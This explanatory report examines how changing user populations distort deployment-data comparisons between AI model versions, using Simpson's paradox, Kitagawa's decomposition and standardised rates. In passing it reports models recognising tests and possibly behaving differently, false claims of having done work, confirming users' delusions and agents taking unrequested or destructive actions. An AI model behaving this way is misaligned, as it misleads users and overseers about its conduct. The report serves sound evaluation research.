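# How changing users distort comparisons between AI model versions

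## What does deployment data show about a model, and whose use does it record?

AI companies release their models as a series of versions, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each version is a single trained release, and it stays the same model even when the company rewrites the software and instructions around it. When a new version comes out, people want to know how its behaviour compares with that of the last one, for example whether it flatters users more, fails more tasks, or takes more actions that nobody approved. Prepared tests give part of the answer, and deployment data, the records of how a model behaves with real users, gives another part.

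Data from real use has one clear advantage over test results, because models can often recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, and about 5% of the real conversations.

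The drawback of deployment data is that nobody controls who the users are. An evaluator can put the same questions to both versions, but in deployment people choose when to use a model and through which app, and those who used the old version in December differ from those who use the new one in March. If flattery rises between the two, the model may have changed or the users may have, and the count alone can't distinguish these causes.

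### From conversations to a rate

A developer's logs record what users sent, what the model replied and, where the model can operate software, the commands it ran. Staff could not read all of this, so the developer draws a random sample and has a second language model classify each conversation, following written instructions on what counts as the behaviour being measured. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic has Claude answer the same questions about every sampled conversation, including how complex the task was and whether it succeeded. The rate for a given answer is the share of sampled conversations that received it.

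Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, took this approach with 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions at odds with their own values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting someone's grasp of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

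The team measured the classifiers' mistakes against human labels. The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept. The grader came within one point of the human rating more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-point scale. These errors distort a comparison between versions less than they distort the rate itself, provided that the classifier makes them equally often for both versions. That may not hold, since two versions may write in quite different styles.

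Williams and colleagues instead have graders look at single replies, and they report incidents per 100,000 replies. For example, about 259 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies contained a false claim that the model had done some work. The choice of unit affects whose use counts most. *Clio* (2024), a paper on the Anthropic analysis tool that Sharma's team used, describes two ways to draw a sample. Picking conversations at random gives long and short ones equal weight, while picking replies at random and then retrieving their conversations includes long ones more often. Under both methods the sample represents traffic, so someone who opens twenty conversations a day has twenty times the weight of someone who opens one.

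### Who is missing from the sample

Samples also leave out whole classes of users. For their main analyses, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI employees and business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, as well as the coding tool Codex and the API, through which developers' software sends requests to a model. *Clio* also leaves out Anthropic's Teams and Enterprise customers and those whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data. The remaining data is largely consumer chat. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude.ai data as recording consumers' use and API data as recording mostly businesses' use, so a rate measured on Claude.ai is weak evidence of how the same version behaves in a bank's customer-service software.

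Researchers outside the companies see a different selection of users. Coding agents, models that edit files and run commands for a programmer, leave traces of their sessions in public code repositories. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions and summarises two earlier collections, one of 11,579 sessions across 1,300 repositories and one of 6,000 sessions. These records are valuable because outsiders rarely see deployment data. But programmers whose employers keep their repositories private leave no such traces.

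Even a well-drawn sample may cover several model versions. About 60% of the conversations in the December sample from Claude.ai ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rest ran on other versions. The 0.076% figure therefore describes Claude.ai as a whole in one week of December. Getting a figure for Sonnet 4.5 would require splitting the sample by version and then examining which users had chosen each version.

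### What moves a rate

Three things feed into a rate: the model, the product around it, and the people and requests that reach it. (The phrase in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is that an agent's autonomy is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".)

A product is the way a user reaches a model, such as a chat app, a coding tool or the API. Each product has its own instructions, tools and default settings. Anthropic rated on a five-point scale how much Claude decided for itself, and sessions in its coding tool, Claude Code, scored 0.26 points higher than chat sessions even when both ran on Sonnet models. Some of that gap may come from differences in who chooses a coding tool, and the figure alone can't separate the effect of the users from the effect of the tool.

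Rates can also drift while the version stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and found that, for the median kind, the rate varied more during the life of one version than it changed from that version to the next. The change between versions was larger only for the kinds with the largest swings. They interpret this result cautiously because OpenAI was updating the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model during the same months. Even so, the finding makes it harder to attribute a before-and-after difference to the change of model.

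The rate of risky conversations also depends on what users ask for. In the Claude.ai sample, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of the kind Sharma and colleagues were looking for. For software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic, the figure was below 1%. If half the programmers left Claude.ai for a separate coding tool, the overall rate on Claude.ai would rise even if the model stayed the same.

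The shares of traffic that come from each group of users are the user mix. The frequency of a behaviour over all traffic, with the groups lumped together, is the pooled rate. If group *g* supplies a share $w_g$ of the traffic and shows the behaviour at a rate $r_g$, the pooled rate is

$$R = \sum_g w_g \, r_g$$

so it moves whenever the shares move, even if every $r_g$ stands still. It can even move in the opposite direction from the rate inside every group, an effect that statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

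### Disposition and observed rate

An observed rate is different from a model's disposition, which is its tendency to behave in a certain way under given conditions, whoever is using it. Most people who compare versions want to know the disposition.

Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a folder it should leave alone in one of every hundred sessions, whoever is using it. Beginners have set the agent to ask before each action and refuse the deletion, while experts have approved all actions in advance, so the deletion goes through. The log then shows no wrongful deletions for beginners and one per hundred sessions for experts, although the agent is equally likely to attempt one with either group. If experts grow from a fifth of sessions to half, the overall rate rises from 2 to 5 wrongful deletions per 1,000 sessions, and a reader who saw only that rate would conclude that the agent had become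 more reckless.

Researchers who design tests have encountered the same distinction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that existing indicators of a model's tendencies are mostly "mere aggregates", whereas the measurement of ability has begun to separate how capable a model is from how hard its questions were. The paper proposes doing the same for tendencies, which it calls propensities, by extending a family of methods from educational testing. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on that proposal. Each of its test items has a lower and an upper bound on the tendency the item calls for, and the model's position on the scale is estimated from its responses to many items. The estimate depends on knowing what each item calls for, which is not known for deployment data because users write the items and nobody annotates them beforehand.

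### Changed users and changed habits

The user mix shifts in four main ways.

- Later adopters join, and they differ from the first ones: Anthropic describes its early users as highly technical, while its most recent users bring tasks that command lower wages.
- Traffic moves between products, as when people who once pasted code into a chat window start to use a coding agent.
- Plans, the free or paid subscriptions that set which models, limits and default settings a user gets, open a version to some people and close it to others.
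- Users switch versions or providers, and those who leave a model are seldom a random selection of those who used it.

All four change who produces the traffic. A rate can also change because the same people behave differently. They may learn to write better instructions, bring harder problems, or stop reading the warnings. In the formula above, new users change the shares $w_g$, while new habits and a new model both change the rates $r_g$.

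Changes in who uses a model and changes in how people use it need different remedies. If the mix of users has changed, an analyst can compare the versions within each group, such as beginners, or recompute both pooled rates with the same group shares. Neither method corrects for changed habits when the people whose habits changed stay in the same group. For that, the analyst needs to randomly assign people to the two versions over the same period, or give both versions the same fixed set of requests.

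In practice, changes in a model are hard to tell apart from changes in its users. Sharma and colleagues also looked at the trend from late 2024 to late 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People who rate replies are an unusual group of users. The share of worrying interactions rose over the year, sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but that timing alone doesn't show that the new models caused the rise.

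The team first checked whether the subjects had changed. High-risk subjects had become more common, but the rate had also risen within those subjects, so the shift could not explain the whole trend. Signs of distress among users had risen too, and the team could not choose between several explanations. More distressed people might have begun to leave ratings, the same people might have grown more willing to talk about their distress, or users might have been having a worse year, which the team thinks unlikely. Better models alone could have produced the first effect, because once a model stops failing at basic tasks, fewer people leave angry ratings about those failures, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the rest. The rise was also gradual, whereas one would expect a jump if the release alone had caused it. Sharma and colleagues decline to name a single cause, and I don't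 think this evidence would let anyone do so.

### Why agents make the problem sharper

Users influence a chatbot's text mainly through their requests, but with an agent they also decide what the model is able to do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) lists the permissions that a coding agent may ask for: to run commands, open files, and install other people's software. Whether an action is logged depends on the user's answer, and the answers change over time. The paper cites research in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they had seen it, and usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code more often switched on automatic approval and more often interrupted the agent. Counts of "actions without approval" and of interruptions would both reflect these differences in user behaviour.

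Some measures of success have the same weakness. In one of the collections that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* summarises, only 44% of the code written by agents survived into the programmers' final saved work. That figure depends on what the programmers chose to keep as well as on the quality of the agents' code, so a fussier group would have produced a lower figure with the same agents.

Users also bring their own tasks, which matter as much as permissions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A classifier rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-step scale, based on how precise the instructions were, what the user asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. One instruction led to about five actions by the agent in a typical novice session and about twelve in a typical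 expert session. An analyst who saw only the logs, without the ratings, might think the sessions came from two different models.

Much of that gap is associated with other factors. When the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with about 9% more actions per instruction. Over four steps, that compounds to roughly 40%, whereas the raw figure more than doubled. The control for model family is coarse, since a family contains several versions, and the classifier inferred expertise from the same transcripts that recorded the agent's actions. Even so, a 40% difference in actions per instruction is large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a new release.

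## How can a pooled comparison point the wrong way?

A new version can behave better than the old one with every group of users and still have a worse pooled rate. An example with invented figures shows how.

A company replaces its model with a new version and counts, for each version, the sessions in which the model took an action the user had not requested. Such actions fall from 1% to 0.8% of sessions among chat users, and from 6% to 5% among coding users. Over the same period, coding users' share of sessions grows from 20% to 60%.

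| Group | Share of sessions, old version | Rate, old version | Share of sessions, new version | Rate, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat users | 80% | 1% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Coding users | 20% | 6% | 60% | 5% |
| All users | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 3.32% |

The pooled rates in the bottom row are sums of share times rate:

- Old version: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 6% = 0.8% + 1.2% = 2.0%
- New version: 0.40 × 0.8% + 0.60 × 5% = 0.32% + 3.0% = 3.32%

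Out of 10,000 sessions with the old version, 200 contain an unrequested action, 80 of them in chat and 120 in coding. Out of 10,000 with the new version, 332 do, 32 in chat and 300 in coding. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the new version was about two-thirds worse, although it had a lower rate in both groups, an example of Simpson's paradox. The total rose because there are now three times as many coding sessions, and under both versions these contain unrequested actions about six times as often as chat sessions.

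### Splitting the rise into mix and rates

Demographers have long had to deal with the same problem. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if its death rate is lower at every age. In *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955), the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to divide such a difference into a part due to the shares and a part due to the rates. With 0 for the old version and 1 for the new, her method is

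$$R_1 - R_0 = \sum_g (w_{g1} - w_{g0})\,\frac{r_{g0} + r_{g1}}{2} \;+\; \sum_g (r_{g1} - r_{g0})\,\frac{w_{g0} + w_{g1}}{2}$$

The first sum is the mix effect. It takes the change in each group's share and multiplies it by the average of that group's two rates. The second sum is the rate effect, which multiplies the change in each group's rate by the average of its two shares. In the example, with effects in percentage points:

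| Group | Change in share | Average rate | Mix effect | Change in rate | Average share | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat users | −0.40 | 0.9% | −0.36 | −0.2 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| Coding users | +0.40 | 5.5% | +2.20 | −1.0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Total | | | +1.84 | | | −0.52 |

The growth in coding sessions raised the pooled rate by 1.84 points, and the lower rates within the groups reduced it by 0.52, which gives the observed rise of 1.32 points.

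Without Kitagawa's averages, the two effects would not add up to the total change. Applying the change in shares to the old rates gives +2.0 points, and applying the change in rates to the old shares gives −0.36. These sum to 1.64, which is 0.32 points more than the total change. The difference arises because shares and rates changed together. The added coding sessions ran at 5%, but the calculation counted them at the old rate of 6%. Kitagawa's averages split this difference equally between the two effects.

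"Effect" is a bookkeeping term here. The −0.52 includes any change in users' habits as well as whatever the new model contributed.

### Comparing both versions at one mix

Another way to remove the change in mix is to apply one set of shares to both versions, which gives each a standardised rate. The epidemiologist Miettinen defines this kind of adjusted rate as the overall rate a population would have had if its structure had been different but the rates within its groups had stayed the same.

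At the old mix, with 20% coding sessions, the old version's rate stays at 2.0%, and the new version's becomes 0.80 × 0.8% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.64%. At the new mix, with 60% coding sessions, the old version's rate becomes 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 6% = 4.0%, and the new version's stays at 3.32%.

| Mix applied to both versions | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% coding | 2.0% | 1.64% | −0.36 points |
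| 60% coding | 4.0% | 3.32% | −0.68 points |

The new version is better at either mix. The average of the two differences is −0.52, which is Kitagawa's rate effect.

The improvement looks almost twice as large at the new mix, because coding users improved by more points and count for more there. The relative improvements are close, with the standardised rate falling by 18% at the old mix and 17% at the new one. However, an analyst must also choose how to calculate the relative change. Dividing one standardised rate by the other gives a ratio of averages, which is 1.64/2.0 = 0.82 at the old mix. Averaging the ratios inside each group (0.80 for chat and 0.83 for coding) gives 0.81 at the same mix. Keiding and Clayton, in a history of standardisation, describe how attention moved from comparing overall rates to comparing rates inside groups, which led to the regression models that now dominate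 the field.

The choice of mix matters much more when the rate falls in one group and rises in another. Suppose the new version had cut the rate among chat users from 1% to 0.5% but raised it among coding users from 6% to 7%. With 20% coding sessions, the standardised rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. With 60%, it would rise from 4.0% to 4.4%. Both results are correct, and which version is better depends on who will use it. An analyst who published only one result would determine which version looked better by choosing the mix.

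### When the direction flips

With two groups, one group's gain in share is the other's loss, so the mix effect reduces to a single product. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the share of coding sessions under the old and the new version. Let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the average rates, over the two versions, for chat and coding users. Then

$$\text{mix effect} = (c_1 - c_0)(\bar b - \bar a)$$

which is the shift in shares times the gap between the groups. Now let $I$ be the improvement inside the groups, meaning the fall in each group's rate weighted by its average share. This is the rate effect with its sign changed. The pooled rate changes by the mix effect minus $I$, so when both groups improve, the comparison reverses if

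$$(c_1 - c_0)(\bar b - \bar a) > I$$

In the example, the shift is 0.40 and the gap is 5.5 − 0.9 = 4.6 points, so their product is 1.84 points. That is more than three times the improvement of 0.52 points, so the pooled rate moves in the wrong direction.

A much smaller shift would have been enough to reverse the comparison. If coding users make up a share $c$ of sessions, the new version's pooled rate is 0.8 + 4.2$c$ per cent, which equals the old version's 2.0% when $c$ is about 0.286. The new version would therefore look worse if coding users grew from 20% of sessions to 29%, even though it is better with every group of users.

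The pooled comparison can't reverse if the groups have the same shares under both versions, or the same average rates, because one factor in the product is then zero. For any number of groups, a pooled rate also lies between the lowest and highest of the group rates that go into it. So if the new version's highest group rate is below the old version's lowest, no shift in users can make the new version look worse. A more modest improvement is at risk of reversal wherever groups differ as much as chat and coding users do in the example.

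Real gaps can be that large. In Sharma and colleagues' sample from Claude.ai, the rate of risky conversations was at least about 7 percentage points higher for relationships and lifestyle than for software development. If a tenth of all traffic moved from software to relationships, the pooled rate would rise by at least about 0.7 points even if the model did not change.

### Changes that the mix hides, exaggerates or invents

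A shift in users can make a pooled comparison misleading without reversing its direction. Each row below starts from the same old version, which has 20% coding sessions and a pooled rate of 2.0%.

| New share of coding sessions | New rates (chat, coding) | New pooled rate | What happens to the real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.6% | 0.8%, 5% | 2.0% | The mix hides it |
| 5% | 0.8%, 5% | 1.01% | The mix exaggerates it |
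| 60% | 1%, 6% | 4.0% | There was none, and the mix invents one |

In the top row, the extra coding sessions exactly cancel the improvement, so the developer might drop a training method that worked. In the middle row, most coding users have left, perhaps for a separate product. The pooled rate halves, although the rate falls by only a fifth among chat users and a sixth among coding users. This is probably the easiest of the three errors to miss, because a developer who hoped for an improvement has little reason to question a large one. In the bottom row, the rate doubles although the two versions behave identically with both groups.

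The same thing can happen inside a group, so the result of a split depends on how finely the analyst divides the users. Suppose the coding sessions in the example are of two kinds, short scripts and large codebases. Under the old version, each kind makes up half of coding sessions, with rates of 2% and 10%, which average to 6%. Under the new version, the rates are 2.5% and 12.5%, but short scripts now make up three-quarters of coding sessions, so the average is 5%. The new version is worse at both kinds of coding work, and looks better on coding overall only because more of the sessions are short scripts.

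Applying Kitagawa's method to the three groups (chat, scripts and codebases) gives a mix effect of +0.99 points and a rate effect of +0.33. The total is still 1.32, but the rate effect has changed sign. An analyst with only the two-group table could not have discovered this, because both sets of figures produce the same table. The analyst would also need some knowledge of what users were doing and a log that recorded it.

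### Yule's mixed records and Simpson's dirty cards

The two original papers on the paradox start with associations that appear or vanish when records are pooled, and neither paper depends on a reversal. In 1903 the British statistician Yule, in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*, warned of fallacies that come from mixing distinct records. In his example, half of all fathers and half of all sons have some attribute, but only 10% of mothers and daughters do, and it does not pass from father to son or from mother to daughter. If the father-son and mother-daughter records are combined in equal numbers, 13 of every 30 parents with the attribute (43%) have a child with it, compared with 30% of all parents. The attribute seems to run in families only because most parents who have it are fathers, and their records list only sons, who have it more often than daughters.

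Yule then derived the size of the false association when no real one exists inside either group. Converted from his counts to this report's terms, it is the shift in shares times the gap between the groups, the same product that drives the mix effect. He also noticed that pooling records that pair fathers with daughters and mothers with sons creates a false association in the opposite direction, which he called "disinheritance". The two errors cancel when all four kinds of record are pooled.

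Some people argued that vaccination only seemed to protect against smallpox because the vaccinated were richer and lived in more sanitary conditions. Yule proposed a within-group comparison, looking only at people in sanitary conditions, or only at people in insanitary ones, to see whether the vaccinated still did better. He also proposed a way to prevent the error in experiments. If women die of a disease more often than men, and doctors give a new antitoxin mostly to men, the antitoxin will appear to cure people even if it is useless. Giving it to the same proportion of each sex removes the error. For model versions, this means giving the new version to the same proportion of each group of users, though a gradual rollout can upset that balance even inside an experiment.

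The paradox is named after a later statistician. In *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, Simpson (1951) called the dangers of merging tables "well known" and gave an example he considered more curious, in which a treatment helps both men and women. Among men, 62% survive with treatment (8 of 13) and 57% without it (4 of 7). Among women, 44% survive with treatment (12 of 27) and 40% without it (2 of 5). When the sexes are combined, exactly half of the patients survive with or without treatment. The benefit is hidden because women, who survive less often, make up a larger share of the treated patients than of the untreated. Many later writers use "Simpson's paradox" for a vanishing difference like this one as well as for a full reversal.

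Simpson used the same numbers for a pack of cards that a baby had been playing with. Red cards are slightly more likely than black ones to be plain (not a king, queen or knave) among both the dirty cards and the clean ones, but there is no such difference in the whole pack. Simpson thought the whole pack gave the sensible answer for the cards, but he thought it absurd to reject a treatment that helped both sexes. The numbers alone therefore can't determine which comparison is right, and adjusting for groups is the wrong choice for some questions about model versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* also treats the mathematics of the paradox separately from its role in causal inference.

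Simpson's paper contains another warning that applies when versions are compared by odds, the number of failures per success, as in many statistical models. If the mix of groups is the same under both versions, the pooled difference in rates is an average of the differences within the groups, but the pooled change in odds may not be. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy under both versions. Failures fall from 80% to 50% on hard tasks and from 50% to 20% on easy ones, so the pooled failure rate falls from 65% to 35%, the same 30-point drop as in each group. The odds of failure fall to 25% of their old value in each group, but only to 29% when pooled. The discrepancy is small for rare behaviours, because their odds and rates are almost equal.

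### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1975 Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined 12,763 applications for entry in autumn 1973 to see whether the applicant's sex had influenced the decision. Berkeley admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women, according to DePaul University's teaching page *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Most of the apparent bias disappears when the applications are broken down by department. Research Features' *Simple formula demystifies Simpson's paradox* reports that, of 85 departments, four showed a significant bias against women and six against men.

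(Retellings often add that someone sued Berkeley over these figures, and *The quantification of Simpson's paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* repeats the claim. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) describes a search for the court's opinion, which ended with the conclusion that the case never existed.)

Figures for the six largest departments show how the gap arose. They come from the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, which takes them from a statistics textbook.

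| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Applications from men | Applications from women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of applicants of either sex, while the other four departments admitted at most 37% of either sex. About half of the men applied to A or B, but only 7% of the women did.

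This table doesn't quite show Simpson's paradox under the strict definition, because the departments don't all contradict the pooled figure. Women had the higher admission rate in A, B, D and F, but men had it in C and E. A standardised rate helps here because it weighs the disagreeing departments against each other. The University of Pennsylvania applied each sex's admission rates to the combined pool of 4,526 applicants and got 39% for men and 43% for women. Kitagawa's method gives a similar result. It splits the pooled gap in men's favour, 14.2 points before rounding, into +17.7 points from the choice of department and −3.5 from admission rates within departments.

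The women's four-point lead comes almost entirely from department A, where only 108 women applied. Across the other five departments, the differences between men and women nearly cancel out. A standardised comparison of two model versions can also depend on one small group, and readers can check for this only if the analyst also publishes each group's rate and size.

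## How do early adopters differ from later users?

A growing service's mix of users changes every month as new people join. The effect on comparisons between versions depends on how much the newcomers differ from existing users. Anthropic (2026) measured this difference for Claude in *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index. The company sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai and the API between 5 and 12 February 2026, around the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

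Anthropic split users by tenure, the time since they signed up, and compared accounts at least six months old with all newer ones. Other cutoffs gave similar results. Users with the older accounts were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work. People who had signed up a year earlier used it for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. The table also shows the ten most common tasks' share of conversations and the report's averages for success and schooling, which the trade publication PPC Land reprints.

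| | Accounts under six months old | Accounts six months or older |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, as assessed by Claude | 66.7% | 73.1% |
| Schooling needed to understand the prompts | 11.5 years | 12.3 years |
| Share of conversations on the ten most common tasks | 22.2% | 20.7% |

Requests for help with AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for start-ups were among those whose users had the longest average tenure. Requests for haikus, sports scores and party food came mostly from newer users. Newer users were also 8.7 percentage points more likely to hand over a whole task in one instruction, while established users more often went back and forth with Claude to improve the result.

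The 6.4-point gap in success shows roughly how much an influx of newcomers can lower a pooled success rate. Suppose newer accounts supplied half of all conversations under an old version and 70% under its successor, and each group succeeded as often as before. The pooled rate would fall from 69.9% to 68.6%. This 1.3-point drop is small, but a new version may well improve success by no more than that, and the pooled rate would then show no progress.

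### Success on the same tasks

Established users might succeed more often because they handle Claude better, or because they bring it tasks that it does well. Anthropic ran three regressions to tell these apart. In simplified form, each one is

$$S_i = b\,T_i + a_{k(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $T_i$ is 1 if the user's account was at least six months old. The term $a_{k(i)}$ is a baseline success rate for conversations of the same kind, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else. The coefficient $b$ is the gap between established and newer users. Its size depends on how finely the baselines divide the conversations.

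- With one baseline for all conversations, the gap was about 5 percentage points. This compares established users with newer ones whatever they were doing. (It is a little below the 6.4 points in the table, perhaps because Anthropic ran the regressions on individual records subject to privacy thresholds.)
- With a separate baseline for each task, the gap was about 3 points. The tasks came from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does, and from clusters of similar requests, such as valuing particular companies. Only differences between people doing the same narrow task count here.
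- With further baselines for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation, the gap was about 4 points.

So the choice of task accounts for roughly two of the original five points. The gap grew from 3 to 4 points with extra controls because, within the same task, established users more often worked under conditions in which success was rarer, for example in certain countries or for certain purposes. Anthropic doesn't identify these conditions.

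The raw gap determines how far newcomers move a pooled rate, because they bring their own tasks. The controlled gap is closer to what experience contributes, although it could miss part of that contribution. If a year of use teaches someone which jobs are worth giving to Claude, a regression that holds the job fixed doesn't count the benefit of choosing better jobs.

All of these figures rely on Claude's reading of the transcripts, and nobody asked the users whether they got what they wanted. If newcomers state their aims less clearly, a classifier may record a vague request as a failure. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, ran into this problem when they used OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini to judge whether users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot had completed their tasks. Two human annotators agreed on only 62% of a test sample. The model also labelled conversations from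 a second, public dataset, and when people read the ones it had marked incomplete, they found that most of these users had no concrete task. Some had typed only "Hi". Anthropic used a different classifier, but newcomers who open Claude to see what it does could lower Claude's measured success rate in the same way.

### Newcomers, holidays and the Super Bowl

Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. Prompts became slightly simpler, requiring 11.9 years of schooling instead of 12.2. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations. Anthropic attributes part of the change to an increase in sign-ups from around February, which brought in more casual users. Its Super Bowl advertisements also ran during the sampling period, so the newer accounts in the tenure comparison included an unusually large number of people trying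 Claude for the first time.

A comparison between countries shows a similar pattern. In its January report on the November sample, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use was most common in rich countries, while coursework was most common in the poorest. Anthropic attributes this to an adoption curve in which early users tend to have a specific technical or educational purpose, and casual use grows once the wider public arrives. Rich and poor countries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a record of one country's users over time.

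School holidays complicate the comparison between November and February. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, but many students were on winter break in February. It fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on holiday and by 5 points where schools were in session. If coursework would have fallen by 5 points everywhere without the holidays, then the holidays explain about two points of the overall seven-point fall.

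A drop in coursework conversations also raises the share of every other category, even if the number of personal conversations stays the same. An analyst can remove this effect by excluding coursework from both samples. Personal use then rises from 43% to 48% of the remaining conversations, so students' absence did not cause the whole increase.

Newcomers alone can't easily explain the rest. The newest users were only 6 percentage points more likely than users with year-old accounts to be having a personal conversation. By the formula for the mix effect, if the share of conversations from brand-new accounts rose by 20 points and the share from year-old accounts fell by the same amount, personal use would rise by only 1.2 points. A larger effect would require February's newcomers to have been much more casual than November's, which is possible given the advertising. Users were also moving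 coding work from Claude.ai to other products, and established users who program elsewhere look more casual in the remaining chat data.

The mix of uses also varies by day of the week. Anthropic (2026) reports in the June edition of the index that personal use rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, a swing twice as large as the change from November to February. The two earlier editions each sampled seven days, so they included the same number of weekend days. If a developer compared the first three days of a new version with the last full week of the old one, the shares of weekend days would differ.

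### Expertise is different from tenure

Someone who has used Claude for a year may still know little about the task at hand. Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which covered October 2025 to April 2026, rated this knowledge separately for each session, from novice to expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by specifying exactly which rules a script must enforce and noticing the one case it gets wrong. The same person can therefore be at opposite ends of the scale in two sessions on the same day. Tenure measures only the days since sign-up, however rarely the person has logged in.

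Expert sessions contain more actions per instruction than novice ones, and the gap in written output is even wider. Each prompt led to about 600 words of output in a typical novice session and 3,200 in an expert one. With the same controls that shrank the gap in actions, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 13% more words. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 63% more words, far less than the fivefold difference in the raw figures.

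Anthropic used a stricter measure of success than the tenure study did. A session counts as a verified success only if a classifier judges that the user achieved the goal and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, code committed to the project's records, or the user saying that the result works.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
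| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Sessions in trouble that the user abandoned | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, from people in the same broad type of occupation. Most of the gain comes between the novice and intermediate levels. Anthropic counts a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code.

Part of the association between expertise and success may come from how they are measured. One sign of expertise is what the user asks Claude to verify, and passing tests count as hard evidence of success. A user who tells Claude to run the tests can therefore raise both the expertise rating and the chance of a verified success. The gap in partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence, is less affected by this problem and is still about 14 points.

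The study also found that, in sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Success rose in both groups over the seven months, and the five-point gap stayed about the same. A change in the mix of programmers and other users can't raise the success rate within both groups, so this is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the pooled rate would be.

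It is still unclear how much of the improvement came from the models. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in those months, but the work also changed. Repairs to broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. If repairs are harder to complete than the work that replaced them, success would rise in both occupations even without better models. The users may also have become more skilled. To separate these causes, an analyst would need the trend in success for each kind of work and each model version, among users of similar expertise.

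### Learning, selection and survivorship

There are three common explanations for why established users do better. They may have learned from experience. They may have been more capable from the start, because technical people tend to sign up early (selection at sign-up). Or the people who got poor results may have left, leaving only the more successful ones in the data (survivorship bias). Survivorship bias can produce a gap of realistic size even if nobody learns anything.

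Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Half have simple needs, and Claude succeeds in 76% of their conversations. The other half have harder ones, and Claude succeeds in 60%. If everyone talks to Claude equally often, the overall success rate is 68%. Six months later, 375 people from the first half and 125 from the second still use Claude, and their combined rate is 72%. That is 4 percentage points higher than the rate for a new cohort with the original mix of users, even though no individual's rate has changed. The gap is as large as the one in Anthropic's full regression.

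Controlling for task and country would not remove this effect if the awkward needs differ within a task. Anthropic acknowledges this, noting that it cannot observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. Surveys of current users miss such people too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, found that 56% of the ChatGPT users it reached had been using the product for more than 18 months, and warns that dissatisfied people may already have left. Daily users in that survey were more satisfied than less frequent users, with average scores of 3.89 and 3.28, though the less frequent group had only 25 people. Since daily users generate more traffic, deployment data gives even more weight to people who like the product.

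Each explanation makes a prediction that a company could check in its own records.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
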